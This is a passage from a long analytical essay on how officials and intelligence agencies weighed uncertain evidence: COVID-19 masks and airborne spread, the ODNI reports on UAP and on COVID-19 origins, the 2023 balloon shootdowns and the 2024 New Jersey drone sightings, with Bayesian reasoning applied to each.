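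The Bangladeshi result is well below the hopes of April 2020. In the formula above, a 9% cut in transmission from raising p from 13% to 42% implies that e is about 16%, not 60%. The true figure could be higher, since people also caught the virus outside their villages. Masks of that kind would not have stopped an epidemic with an R₀ of 2.4, but they would still have been worth wearing, because a few per cent fewer infections is a large benefit for the price of a piece of cloth.

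In January 2023 Jefferson and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles trial evidence. They concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to illness resembling flu or COVID-19. Many commentators reported this as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading, because the review had examined programmes to promote masks and its results were inconclusive.

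### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." Agencies divided respiratory diseases into those that spread in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and those that spread in aerosols, which float. They set the boundary between droplets and aerosols at a diameter of 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The Department of Health and Social Care's *COVID-19 Guidance for infection prevention and control in healthcare settings* (2020) was adapted from British guidance on pandemic influenza.

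Basic physics implies a much higher boundary. A small sphere of diameter d and density ρ falls through still air at a speed of about ρgd²/18μ, where g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the viscosity of air. From a height of 1.5 metres, a 5-micrometre drop of water takes about 33 minutes to reach the floor, a 20-micrometre drop about 2 minutes and a 100-micrometre drop about 5 seconds. A gentle draught of 10 centimetres a second can carry the 20-micrometre drop 12 metres in those two minutes, but the agencies' definition classed it as a droplet that falls close by.

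Officials' main argument against airborne spread was that most people caught the virus at close range. That pattern would be expected whether the virus spread through droplets or floating particles, because floating particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out, just as smoke is thickest near the smoker. The pattern therefore barely favored either explanation (its likelihood ratio was close to 1), but officials treated it as support for droplet spread, their default assumption.

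Outbreaks gave better evidence. In a restaurant in Guangzhou in January 2020, one diner apparently infected people at neighbouring tables that shared the airflow of an air conditioner. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Washington State practised for two and a half hours, one of them with cold-like symptoms. Investigators identified 52 confirmed or probable cases among the other 60. The singers had also shared snacks and sat close together, so the choir outbreak alone doesn't prove airborne spread, but so many infections are hard to explain by touch and falling droplets.

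On 14 April a group advising the British government on the physical environment reported that the virus probably spread by aerosol and that the size boundary between aerosols and droplets should be 100 micrometres. Barry Jones, who led a campaign group on airborne spread, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that this advice "was ignored". On 6 July the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, urging health agencies to recognise airborne spread and recommend ventilation. Three days later the WHO said it could not rule out short-range aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms.

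The WHO did not plainly acknowledge in its public guidance that people could inhale the virus from the air until 30 April 2021, and it mostly avoided the word "airborne" until that December. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, later said she regretted that it had not used the word much earlier. In April 2024, after consulting experts from several fields, the WHO published new terminology that dropped the 5-micrometre boundary and used "infectious respiratory particles" for all sizes.

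Official guidance in Britain kept the droplet assumption for more than fifteen months, according to the Hazards Campaign (2026), a workplace safety group. The Inquiry's third report (Hallett, 2026), published in March 2026, found the initial guidance for hospitals flawed because it failed to consider aerosol spread. The report recommended reversing the burden of proof, so that future guidance accounts for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out. The Independent Panel had proposed a similar approach to transmission between people.

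That still leaves open which precautions to take. The Inquiry found no conclusive evidence for giving all health staff FFP3 respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter small particles. This disappointed the doctors' union, the BMA (Tonkin (2026), *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*). The trial evidence is weak. Mark Loeb and colleagues found infections in 10.5% of health workers with surgical masks and 9.3% of those with N95 respirators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But staff could remain almost as exposed as before if institutions must assume that a virus may be airborne before this is proven, yet can wait for proof that respirators work better before providing them.

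### How "no evidence" became "evidence against"

The date on which evidence tips is a judgement, but plausible dates show how long the defaults lasted:

| | Default belief | Who had to prove their case | When the evidence tipped | When advice changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent spread | Only people with symptoms matter | Doctors reporting silent spread | Mid-February 2020 | Early April 2020 (CDC) | About 7 weeks |
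| Masks | Healthy people don't need them | Supporters of public masking | Early March 2020, as a precaution | 3 April (CDC), 5 June (WHO) | 1 to 3 months |
| Airborne spread | Droplets and contact | Aerosol scientists | July 2020 at the latest | April 2021 (WHO) | Almost 10 months |

"No evidence that masks work" can mean that good studies found no effect, or that nobody has run a good study. Officials usually meant the second, but the public often heard the first. Bayes' rule shows how much this confusion matters. If a study has probability π (its power) of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists, then a negative result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by (1 − π)/0.95. At 80% power, this factor, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.21, which is fairly strong evidence against the effect. At 20% power, it is 0.84, which hardly changes the odds.

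The Danish trial had about 80% power to detect a halving of infections, so its negative result is good evidence against an effect that large and against the more hopeful claims of 2020. It is almost no evidence against a modest benefit. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 10%, a trial of that size would have had only about 8% power to detect the effect, and a negative result would have been 0.97 times as likely as if masks did nothing.

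Agencies also required less evidence for their default assumptions than for the alternatives. They recommended cleaning surfaces from the start, without waiting for proof that people often caught the virus from them. *Reflections on the Covid Inquiry Module 2 Report* (Jefferson, 2025) lists the finding in the Inquiry's second report that this route was minimal. Taking precautions against contaminated door handles was sensible in March 2020, and so would have been opening windows, which costs about as little.

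### Would earlier changes have cost trust?

Officials had reason to fear that changing their advice would make them look unreliable, but experiments suggest that false confidence is a bigger risk. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it more. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could win support at first, but that later reversals could reduce trust in science. In experiments on vaccines, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

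In all of these short experiments, people read a few sentences, and none tested a government reversing its advice on masks in the middle of an epidemic. Surveys can't isolate the effect of such a reversal either. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, but there were also disputes over lockdowns, vaccines and party politics during that period. The experiments do suggest that the wording of the first statement matters more than the date of the correction. An agency that had said in March 2020 "we don't yet know whether masks help, and hospitals need the surgical ones" could have recommended cloth masks in April without contradicting itself.

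## 2017 to 2021: Navy sightings, COVID-19 origins and two inconclusive intelligence reports

On 25 June 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published an assessment of UAP. Nine weeks later it summarised the agencies' views on the origin of the coronavirus. It reached no firm conclusion on either question, and both were still open five years later.

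### What the pilots saw

On 14 November 2004 the cruiser USS Princeton, training about 100 miles off San Diego with the carrier USS Nimitz, directed two fighter jets towards an object on its radar. Its operators had been tracking similar contacts for about two weeks. Commander David Fravor and other aviators saw a smooth white object, about 40 feet long and shaped like a Tic Tac mint, moving erratically above a patch of churning water. Fravor said it rose to meet his jet and then shot away faster than anything he had ever seen. Later that day another crew recorded an infrared video of a blurred oval, though the man who filmed it never saw the object with his own eyes.

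The second series of sightings lasted from the summer of 2014 to March 2015. Pilots from the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt reported objects almost daily in their training areas off the East Coast. Bunk's *More UFOs Than Ever Before* quotes a New York Times description of one that looked like a spinning top moving against the wind. Late in 2014, something that looked like a cube inside a sphere passed between two jets flying close together, and the squadron filed a safety report. Two more infrared videos, later known as GIMBAL and GOFAST, date from early 2015.

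The pilots had recently received a more sensitive radar, and at first they assumed the new contacts were false returns. Then their infrared cameras also picked up some of them. That made a pure radar fault unlikely, but it didn't rule out balloons, which the older radar could easily have missed.

### From a front page to an official procedure

On 16 December 2017 the New York Times revealed the UAP programme that the Pentagon had begun in 2009, and it published two of the videos. Politico and the Washington Post ran similar stories the same day. All three newspapers relied heavily on Luis Elizondo, who said he had run the programme and had resigned in October, so their stories were weaker corroboration than three independent reports would have been. *UFOs Won't Go Away* (Kloor, 2019) reports that, days after leaving the Pentagon, Elizondo joined a for-profit entertainment and research company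 co-founded by Tom DeLonge, the former singer of the band Blink-182. The Pentagon later disputed Elizondo's role in the programme. These were reasons to be careful with the commentary that accompanied the videos, but they did not show that the videos were fake.

In March 2019 the Navy set up the first standard procedure for its aviators to report UAP. On 27 April 2020 the Defense Department officially released all three videos, saying it wanted to end doubts about whether the footage was real. It still classed the objects as unidentified. Many viewers conflated the two statements, but authentic footage can still mislead. The Pentagon's UAP office later concluded, for example, that the high speed in GOFAST was an illusion created by the jet's motion. In August 2020 the Pentagon announced a UAP Task Force, and Congress asked for a public report.

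### One balloon in 144 reports

ODNI's nine-page *Preliminary Assessment* (2021) covers incidents from November 2004 to March 2021. The task force had 144 reports from government sources, most from the last two years, after the Navy's reporting procedure became better known. It identified one object with high confidence, a large deflating balloon, and left the other 143 unexplained.

Eighty of the reports, more than half, involved several kinds of sensor, such as radar, infrared and the pilot's own eyes. ODNI concluded from this that most of the objects were probably physical. The inference is reasonable, although the sensors were not fully independent, since crews look and point their cameras where the radar shows an object. It also does little to separate the serious explanations from the harmless ones, because Chinese drones and balloons are both physical objects.

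In 18 incidents, described in 21 reports, the objects seemed to move strangely. Some appeared to hold still in the wind, fly against it, manoeuvre abruptly or move at considerable speed with no visible means of propulsion. ODNI warned that sensor errors, deliberate deception of the sensors or misperception could have produced these observations, and it wanted further analysis. Pilots mostly reported things because they were puzzling, so one would expect the largest errors to be in the strangest seventh of the reports.

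ODNI thought that the cases, once solved, would fall into five categories:

- Airborne clutter, such as birds, balloons, hobby drones and plastic bags.
- Natural atmospheric phenomena, such as ice crystals or temperature changes that register on radar and infrared.
- Secret American projects. ODNI could not confirm that any of these accounted for a report, but it didn't rule them out, contrary to what many people had expected, as The War Zone's *Government Report On UFOs Offers Limited Answers While Drawing The Public Spotlight* noted.
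- Foreign systems from China, Russia, another country or a private group. ODNI had no data showing that any object belonged to a foreign spying programme or reflected a major technical advance by a rival.
- "Other", a category for objects that scientists might need new knowledge to understand. Some readers took this to mean aliens, which the assessment never mentions.

The task force left more than 99% of its cases unexplained, compared with about 6% for Project Blue Book. Most of the difference probably comes from the standard of proof. Blue Book's staff were quick to assign ordinary explanations and filed cases with too little data separately, while the task force explained a case only when it had high confidence. Neither figure is a good measure of how many of the objects were extraordinary.

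ODNI attributed the poor data partly to stigma and to the limits of military sensors. Aviators and analysts described colleagues disparaging them for seeing or discussing UAP, and ODNI thought the risk to their reputations might still keep many witnesses silent. Military sensors were also poorly suited to identifying UAP because they are designed for particular missions. A fighter's radar is good at tracking enemy aircraft, but its software may treat slow or small objects as clutter.

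The third problem was that the reports clustered around American training and testing grounds. Spying would produce that pattern, but ODNI suggested that it might instead reflect a collection bias, since those areas have more of the newest sensors, more attention and explicit guidance to report anomalies. If crews watch one stretch of sky for ten times as many hours as another, they will report about ten times as many objects there even when both contain the same number. The rate of sightings per hour of watching would have distinguished the two explanations, but ODNI did not give it.

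Pilots had reported 11 near misses with UAP, and a collision can destroy a jet whether the object is a balloon or a drone. ODNI therefore called UAP a clear risk to flight safety, but only a possible threat to national security. It recommended standard reporting across the government and more data collection, which is the sensible step when evidence is too weak either to act on or to dismiss. By its next assessment, ODNI had added 247 new reports and 119 older ones to the original 144.

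### Two possible origins

President Biden asked the intelligence agencies in May 2021 to spend 90 days investigating where the coronavirus came from. ODNI (2021) published the key findings on 27 August and a fuller declassified version on 29 October. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, that its officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak, and that the first infection had happened no later than November 2019. Most agencies also thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered the virus.

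The agencies disagreed about how the first person caught the virus. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, every agency considered two explanations plausible: contact with an infected animal or an accident connected with research. The second includes a researcher catching a natural virus while collecting samples in the field, so a "lab leak" need not involve engineering or even a laboratory.

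ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the fuller version, gives the case for each hypothesis. Analysts who favoured a natural origin relied mainly on precedent, since SARS and MERS both came from animals. They also pointed out that markets in Wuhan sold live raccoon dogs and civets in poor conditions, and that hunters, farmers and traders have far more contact with animals than scientists do. Investigators had found no infected animal, but in earlier outbreaks the search had taken years and sometimes failed.

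Analysts who favoured a research accident pointed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose staff collected bat viruses across China and worked on coronaviruses, in these analysts' view without adequate precautions. The closest known relatives of the virus live in bats in Yunnan, far to the southwest, and researchers carrying samples were a plausible link between Yunnan's bat caves and Wuhan. The other side answered that SARS had also appeared in people hundreds of kilometres from the bats that carry its closest relatives.

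No agency had evidence that the institute held the virus or its immediate ancestor before the outbreak. The best-known bat relatives are about 96% to 97% identical to the virus, so they differ from it at roughly a thousand of the genome's 30,000 letters. ODNI thought a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99% identical, which means fewer than 300 differences.

Most of the evidence could not distinguish between the two hypotheses. ODNI calls information that can "diagnostic", meaning that its likelihood ratio is well away from 1. In a two-day exercise in June 2021, analysts compared each report with each hypothesis. They found most reports consistent with both and judged the rest not credible. One much-discussed item was that several of the institute's researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019. ODNI (2023) found that the symptoms could have come from many diseases and that some did not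 fit COVID-19. Some staff at a large institute will have colds in autumn whether or not a virus has escaped.

If the evidence barely changes the odds, the conclusion depends on the odds that analysts start with. The location of the outbreak shows how much those starting odds matter. If the virus had been equally likely to emerge anywhere in urban China, the chance of it emerging in Wuhan, which has 11 million of the country's nearly 900 million city dwellers, would have been about one in 80. A leak from the institute would almost certainly have started there. The location would therefore multiply the odds of a leak by about 80. An analyst who had thought a natural origin 1,000 times as likely as a leak would still favour a natural origin by about 12 to 1, while one who had thought a natural origin 10 times as likely would now favour a leak by 8 to 1.

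Even the figure of 80 is open to dispute, because infected animals don't reach all cities equally, and large cities with good hospitals are more likely to notice a new disease.

Later evidence strengthened the cases for both a natural and a laboratory origin but did not settle the question. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues found that the homes of patients from December 2019 clustered around the Huanan market, including those of patients with no known link to it. Critics reply that investigators had looked hardest near the market, and ODNI had already noted that the early case definition included a connection with it. ODNI suspected the same collection bias in the UAP reports, although Worobey and colleagues argued that it could not explain their pattern. In support of a laboratory origin, a 2018 grant proposal came to light in which American scientists and the Wuhan institute planned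 to insert a feature into bat coronaviruses similar to one that helps the COVID-19 virus infect human cells. The funder rejected the proposal, and no public evidence shows that anyone did the work.

### What "low confidence" means

In August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under ODNI, favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence. The FBI favoured a research accident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three other agencies could not agree.

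American intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence separately. Their official standard defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. Confidence describes the evidence behind that number, and low confidence usually means that the evidence is scant, fragmentary or from doubtful sources. A little new evidence can therefore change a low-confidence judgment considerably. Suppose two people each estimate a 60% chance that a bent coin lands heads, one after seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses and the other after seeing 3 in 5. If the next five tosses are all tails, the first person's estimate hardly changes, while the second's drops to 30%.

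When a decision can't wait, only the probability matters, because the threshold for action is a probability. Confidence helps an official judge how much they could gain by collecting more data first, but it is also easy to misuse as a tiebreaker. *Shane Harris on the ODNI's Coronavirus Assessment* (Patja, Wittes and Harris, 2021) discussed why the minority was more confident than the majority. The FBI's greater confidence could reflect better evidence or a looser standard, and outsiders couldn't tell which because ODNI published only a brief account of the reasons.

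Counting agencies is not much better, because the eight agencies' judgments are far from independent. They read largely the same reports, and ODNI attributed their differences mostly to how they weighed intelligence against scientific papers and gaps in the record.

| | Natural origin | Research accident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 4 agencies and the Council | FBI | 3 |
| June 2023 | 4 agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department | CIA and 1 other |
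| January 2025 | 4 agencies and the Council | FBI, Energy Department, CIA | Apparently 1 |

### Small shifts and large headlines

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2023 that the Energy Department had moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory leak, with low confidence. In *Intelligence is Not the Same Thing as Confidence*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner objected that one agency had made a modest change, yet contrarians and members of Congress behaved as if it had settled the question. He also thought the opposite camp had done harm earlier by lumping accidental leaks together with claims of a deliberate attack, which stifled debate. In March 2021, a joint study by the WHO and China had rated a laboratory escape "extremely unlikely" without access to raw data, and the WHO's director-general then called for further investigation.

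In January 2025, the CIA changed its assessment, saying with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible (The Washington Times, 2025). *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the change came from fresh analysis of existing intelligence. The Biden administration had ordered the analysis, and John Ratcliffe, the new director, who had long favoured the lab-leak theory, released it within days of taking office.

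A *Daily Mail* headline announced that the CIA now said COVID "DID" come from a Chinese lab. Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated the headline misleading. The White House went at least as far with its 2025 web page *Lab Leak*, subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

### The records of 2026

In 2026 a whistleblower and several document releases showed more of how the agencies had reached their positions. On 13 May James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an ODNI review of COVID-19's origins, testified to a Senate committee. According to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*, Erdman said a team of ten CIA analysts re-examined the question in 2022 and 2023, and eight leaned towards a leak. Managers sent them back to reconsider in light of a report that supposedly contradicted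 them, but six of the seven technical experts still favoured a leak. Erdman said managers then replaced the team's conclusion with a statement that the origin might never be precisely known.

The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". Erdman co-founded a group that opposed vaccine mandates and criticised Anthony Fauci, which makes him a partisan witness in one respect. But he conceded that he had found no "smoking gun" proving a deliberate cover-up, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that he rejected an earlier allegation that the CIA had bribed its analysts. The CIA later changed its position without new intelligence, which fits his account that its analysts already leaned towards the new position. It would also fit managers changing their minds, and only the internal drafts could show which happened.

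Two batches of documents followed in June. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning newsroom, had sued for ODNI's later assessments, and on 16 June ODNI (2026) sent it two of them, with passages withheld at the request of seven other agencies or departments. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes the more recent memo, dated 17 January 2025. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but the agencies' names and the details of the reporting are blacked out. The intelligence agencies also planned a panel of outside experts, but nothing public shows that it met.

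On 18 June Tulsi Gabbard, who was about to step down as director of national intelligence, released 67 more documents. The most substantial was a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the laboratory's analysts found that all the conditions for an accidental release had existed in Wuhan, and they gave equal weight to three scenarios: a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus and natural emergence.

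Taken literally, those weights put the chance of a leak at two in three. But analysts often assign equal weights when they can't rank the options, and then the total for a leak depends on how they divided them. If they had split natural emergence into markets, farms and hunting, and kept equal weights, the chance of a leak would have dropped to two in five.

Gabbard's office claimed the release proved much more. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research that Fauci's institute had funded in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, checked the claims against the documents and found no assessment that reached this conclusion. In a July 2021 email chain, officials rejected Fauci as an outside reviewer because people would see him as having a conflict of interest. DiResta considers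 both origins plausible and the question open.

The dispute over withheld files continues. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that Erdman, now retired, said in November 2026 that the intelligence reports remained readable after redaction. If so, that would undercut ODNI's claim that it can't release more of them.

### Two reports from one office

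Days after the UAP assessment came out, the science reporter Dan Vergano asked in BuzzFeed News' *UFOs, Lab Leaks, And Havana Syndrome* (2021) whether intelligence agencies were suited to answering scientific questions. Havana Syndrome refers to unexplained neurological symptoms among American diplomats. The intelligence scholar Loch Johnson told Vergano that the agencies are good at spying and political analysis but weaker on science. Others noted that the public mistakes intelligence reports for something like peer-reviewed journal articles, and that agencies often classify a dull fact to hide how they learned it. This secrecy stops outside scientists from checking the agencies' work.

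Secrecy limited what both 2021 reports could show. ODNI could not publish enough about the Navy's sensors for outsiders to test the 18 strange incidents, and it could not show why the FBI was more confident than the other agencies about COVID-19's origin. But secrecy can't explain why the agencies didn't know the answers. Access to evidence seems to have mattered more than scientific skill. The agencies reached a fairly firm judgement on the diplomats' symptoms, where they could examine their own employees and records. In 2023 five of seven agencies found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, although two agencies softened their positions in January 2025.

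Drezner had made a similar comparison in September 2021, in *The Parallels Between UFOs and Covid-19 Continue* in The Washington Post. In both cases, Drezner wrote, elites had first dismissed an unconventional idea and then come to find it respectable, and both ODNI reports ruled out very little, or only the wildest claims. But the military could collect more data on UAP, whereas ODNI expected the agencies to need China's cooperation to learn where the virus came from. Drezner predicted that within five years the government would probably know more about UFOs than about the origins of COVID-19. The five years are now up, and the prediction has held. Investigators have explained hundreds of newer UAP reports, while the agencies' views on the virus have shifted mostly through rereading existing evidence.

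Drezner also took China's stonewalling as a sign that its leaders feared what an investigation would find. ODNI attributed it partly to their own uncertainty about where an inquiry would lead and partly to anger at political pressure. An unsafe animal trade would embarrass the government almost as much as an unsafe laboratory, so it has reason to obstruct either way, and the obstruction is weak evidence for either origin. Even Chinese cooperation might not be enough now. Investigators will have another chance to record a UAP properly, but they cannot go back to the first infection. Sellers and officials emptied the Huanan market in January 2020, and ODNI warned that traces of infection can vanish when farmers slaughter their animals.

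Governments can guard against infections from both traded animals and laboratories without knowing which led to COVID-19. SARS spread from traded animals to people in 2002, and laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus at work in 2003 and 2004. Even someone who gives the less likely origin only a 20% chance should want to guard against it if the precaution would prevent more than five times as much harm as it costs. Better laboratory masks and ventilation, or a ban on selling live raccoon dogs in city markets, would cost very little compared with a pandemic. Congress has instead put much of its effort into releasing files, which can show how analysts reasoned in 2021 but are unlikely to contain the early patients' samples that ODNI said it lacked.

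## 2023 to 2026: objects shot down and drone scares

For almost two years after ODNI's first UAP assessment, the government responded to unidentified objects mainly by collecting more reports of them. In February 2023 American fighters shot down four objects in eight days. NORAD, the air defence command, had probably never fired on anything over the United States or Canada before. One was a Chinese surveillance balloon, and the other three were probably harmless.

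### The balloon and the velocity gates

The Chinese balloon was about 200 feet tall. It entered American airspace over Alaska, crossed Canada and drifted over the continental United States. Officials knew its origin from intelligence. Because it flew higher than airliners, they could wait until it was over the sea, and an F-22 shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

Two days later General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, said the command had failed to detect four earlier Chinese balloons, according to Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD’s warning system*. Analysts had discovered those flights only later, by reconstructing them.

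NORAD had missed them partly because of how it filtered its radar data. A radar can measure an object's speed from the change in frequency of its echo, and operators set a minimum speed, called a velocity gate, below which the system hides objects. Scott Clancy, a former NORAD director of operations, gave Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues the example of an 80-knot (92 mph) gate. It removes birds and patches of weather, which would otherwise overwhelm the operators, but keeps bombers and cruise missiles, which fly at hundreds of miles per hour. A balloon moves with the wind, so it often falls below the gate.

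The gate is a threshold, like the eye-pressure cutoff for glaucoma, and NORAD lowered some of its gates after the February balloon.

NORAD could have changed the gates earlier. The government had briefed Congress on China's balloon programme in August 2022, and at a briefing on 12 February 2023 a reporter asked VanHerck why the gates had stayed the same. He replied that NORAD hadn't seen a need to change them until it learned from the new balloon how slow such objects were. Melissa Dalton, the senior Pentagon official beside him, added that analysts had understood the earlier flights mostly in retrospect, and that none of those balloons had crossed the whole continental United States. The exchange is in the Department of Defense's transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Dalton's points are fair, but balloons were just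 as slow in August, and the biggest difference in February was that millions of people had watched one go by.

### Three objects in three days

With looser gates and more alert operators, NORAD soon found more slow objects. Fighters destroyed three of them with heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles, which cost roughly $400,000 each. FlightGlobal lists the dates, places and aircraft:

| Date (2023) | Place | Aircraft | What the object probably was |
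|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Off Alaska | F-22 | A private or research balloon |
| 11 February | Yukon, Canada | F-22 | A balloon, possibly a hobby club's |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | F-16 | A private or research balloon |

Officials had little information in the Lake Huron case. On the afternoon of 11 February, NORAD picked up a radar contact about 70 miles north of the border. F-15s reached the area near dusk and found nothing, and radar operators then lost the track. Hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east, near Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm it. The pilots who reached it the next day were flying too fast to see such a small object clearly.

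VanHerck judged that none of the three was a military threat. Dalton said officials had acted "out of an abundance of caution" because the objects had passed near sensitive military sites and flew at heights where an airliner could hit them. When asked about aliens, VanHerck said he hadn't ruled anything out. The next day, a White House spokesman told Americans not to worry about aliens.

On 16 February President Biden said the intelligence agencies thought the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Aviation Week reported the same day that the Yukon object might have belonged to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, a hobby club. Searchers had recovered no debris by then. In September 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CTV published a blurry image of the Yukon object that it had obtained under access-to-information law. Canadian officials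 had considered releasing it soon after the shootdown but feared it would raise more questions.

The base rate should have made officials doubtful from the start. Paul Fetkowitz, whose company supplies weather balloons to the government, told Nawaz and colleagues that about 300 balloons are over the United States on any given day. If China had sent five balloons in five years and each had stayed for a week, there would have been an average of 35/1,825, or about 0.02, Chinese balloons overhead each day, or about one for every 15,000 harmless ones.

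Clancy objected that weather balloons soon come down, whereas NORAD had tracked some of these objects for days, which seemed more typical of spying. But if only three of the 300 balloons stayed up that long, the harmless ones would still outnumber the Chinese ones by about 150 to 1. The odds that an object was harmless were somewhat lower in February 2023, since a country that has just sent one balloon may send another. Clancy also left out hobby balloons, some of which stay up for weeks.

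Lowering the gates was therefore a sensible correction, since it had little downside and produced more data. The shootdowns were probably an overreaction. If an object has a one in 150 chance of being a spy balloon, firing is justified only if letting a spy balloon pass is about 150 times as bad as destroying a harmless one, and VanHerck saw no military threat. The missiles also scattered the best evidence over sea ice, remote forest and a deep lake. NORAD seems to have learned from this. In February 2024 its fighters intercepted a small balloon high over Utah, judged it harmless and let it go.

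### Lights over New Jersey

On 18 November 2024 people in New Jersey began to report groups of large drones flying at night near sensitive sites. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned drones around Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons centre, on 20 November, and around Donald Trump's golf club in Bedminster two days later. On 3 December the FBI opened a tip line because calls about drones were overloading emergency operators.

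Police were among the first to be alarmed. The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* draws on thousands of pages of emails and reports obtained through public-records requests. On 19 November a police captain in the town of Watchung passed on advice to treat the drones as if they might carry explosives. A county counterterrorism coordinator mentioned a concern that foreign nations were involved. Officers on patrol had been told what to expect, as the radar students at Fort Monmouth had in 1951, before they reported formations of four drones, a group of more than 13, and triangular craft with strobing lights.

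The most serious early incident came on 26 November, when a medical helicopter could not land to collect a crash victim because firefighters reported seeing drones near the landing zone. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) investigators later found that three planes were lined up to land at a nearby airport then. The planes were flying almost straight at the firefighters, so they seemed to hover.

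This mistake is easy to make because a plane flying directly towards an observer barely moves across the sky. A light plane at 2,000 feet and 150 miles per hour takes two minutes to get from ten miles away to five, and appears to rise only about two degrees, or four widths of the full moon. At night, with no background to judge by, it looks like a stationary light.

Federal officials said at a White House briefing on 14 December that the FBI had received about 5,000 tips, fewer than 100 of which had produced leads worth pursuing. When FBI analysts mapped the sightings, the densest areas matched the approach paths of the three big New York airports. The Department of Homeland Security had lent the state police special radar, which had found nothing unusual. An FBI official who lived in New Jersey said there had been "a slight overreaction". In a joint statement a few days later, the agencies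 attributed the sightings to lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars.

They could not explain every sighting. A military official at the briefing confirmed that trained guards had seen drones over Picatinny and a naval weapons station, but nobody had found the operators, and the answer about their purpose was "we don't know". The police files also describe how a drone with four propellers, flying above an electrical switching station, turned off its lights and left as an officer approached. A few drones probably did fly where they shouldn't have, and thousands of people then reported aeroplanes as drones. Those reports were not independent, because the same news coverage had prompted people to look up.

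The flight bans did little harm and were reasonable. The FAA later extended them to more than 20 other places in the state for a month. Most of the harm came from fear of drones. Trenton-Mercer Airport grounded its training flights on 3 December because of radar contacts, the fastest moving at 150 knots, a speed more typical of a light plane than a small drone. People also pointed lasers at aircraft, which can dazzle pilots. New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, reports 59 such incidents in the state in December 2024, compared with 49 in all of 2023.

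New Jersey 101.5 also describes the TSA presentation that explained the helicopter incident and the sightings at a nuclear plant and a National Guard centre. Federal officials had this information by 17 December, but the public saw it only much later, when the magazine Reason published it. In the meantime, the new Trump administration said in January 2025 that the FAA had authorised the drones "for research and various other reasons", which is hard to reconcile with a finding that most of them were planes. Trump had promised a full report, but none came.

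Releasing the presentation in December would probably have calmed some people, though it could not have prevented the scare, which was a month old by then. At a briefing on 14 December, officials said in general terms that people had mistaken planes for drones, which few people believe about themselves. A specific case is more persuasive, because anyone can compare the time and place with public flight records. Officials could also have started explaining the sightings sooner. A local police chief wrote on 21 November that the FBI had told his department to issue no press releases, so for weeks the public heard mostly from alarmed witnesses. At the December briefing, officials said there was no known threat but also urged Congress to give them more power to stop drones, which can't have reassured people.

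Openness would have helped less with the sightings at military bases. Nobody knew the explanation, and some people would have suspected a cover-up no matter when officials said so.

### A laser in El Paso

Illegal drone flights are common along the Mexican border, unlike over New Jersey. Homeland Security officials detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the second half of 2024, about 148 a day. Cartels use them to carry drugs and watch border agents.

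In early February 2026 the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a high-energy laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Texas. CBP fired it at what its officers believed was a cartel drone. An unnamed US official said the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

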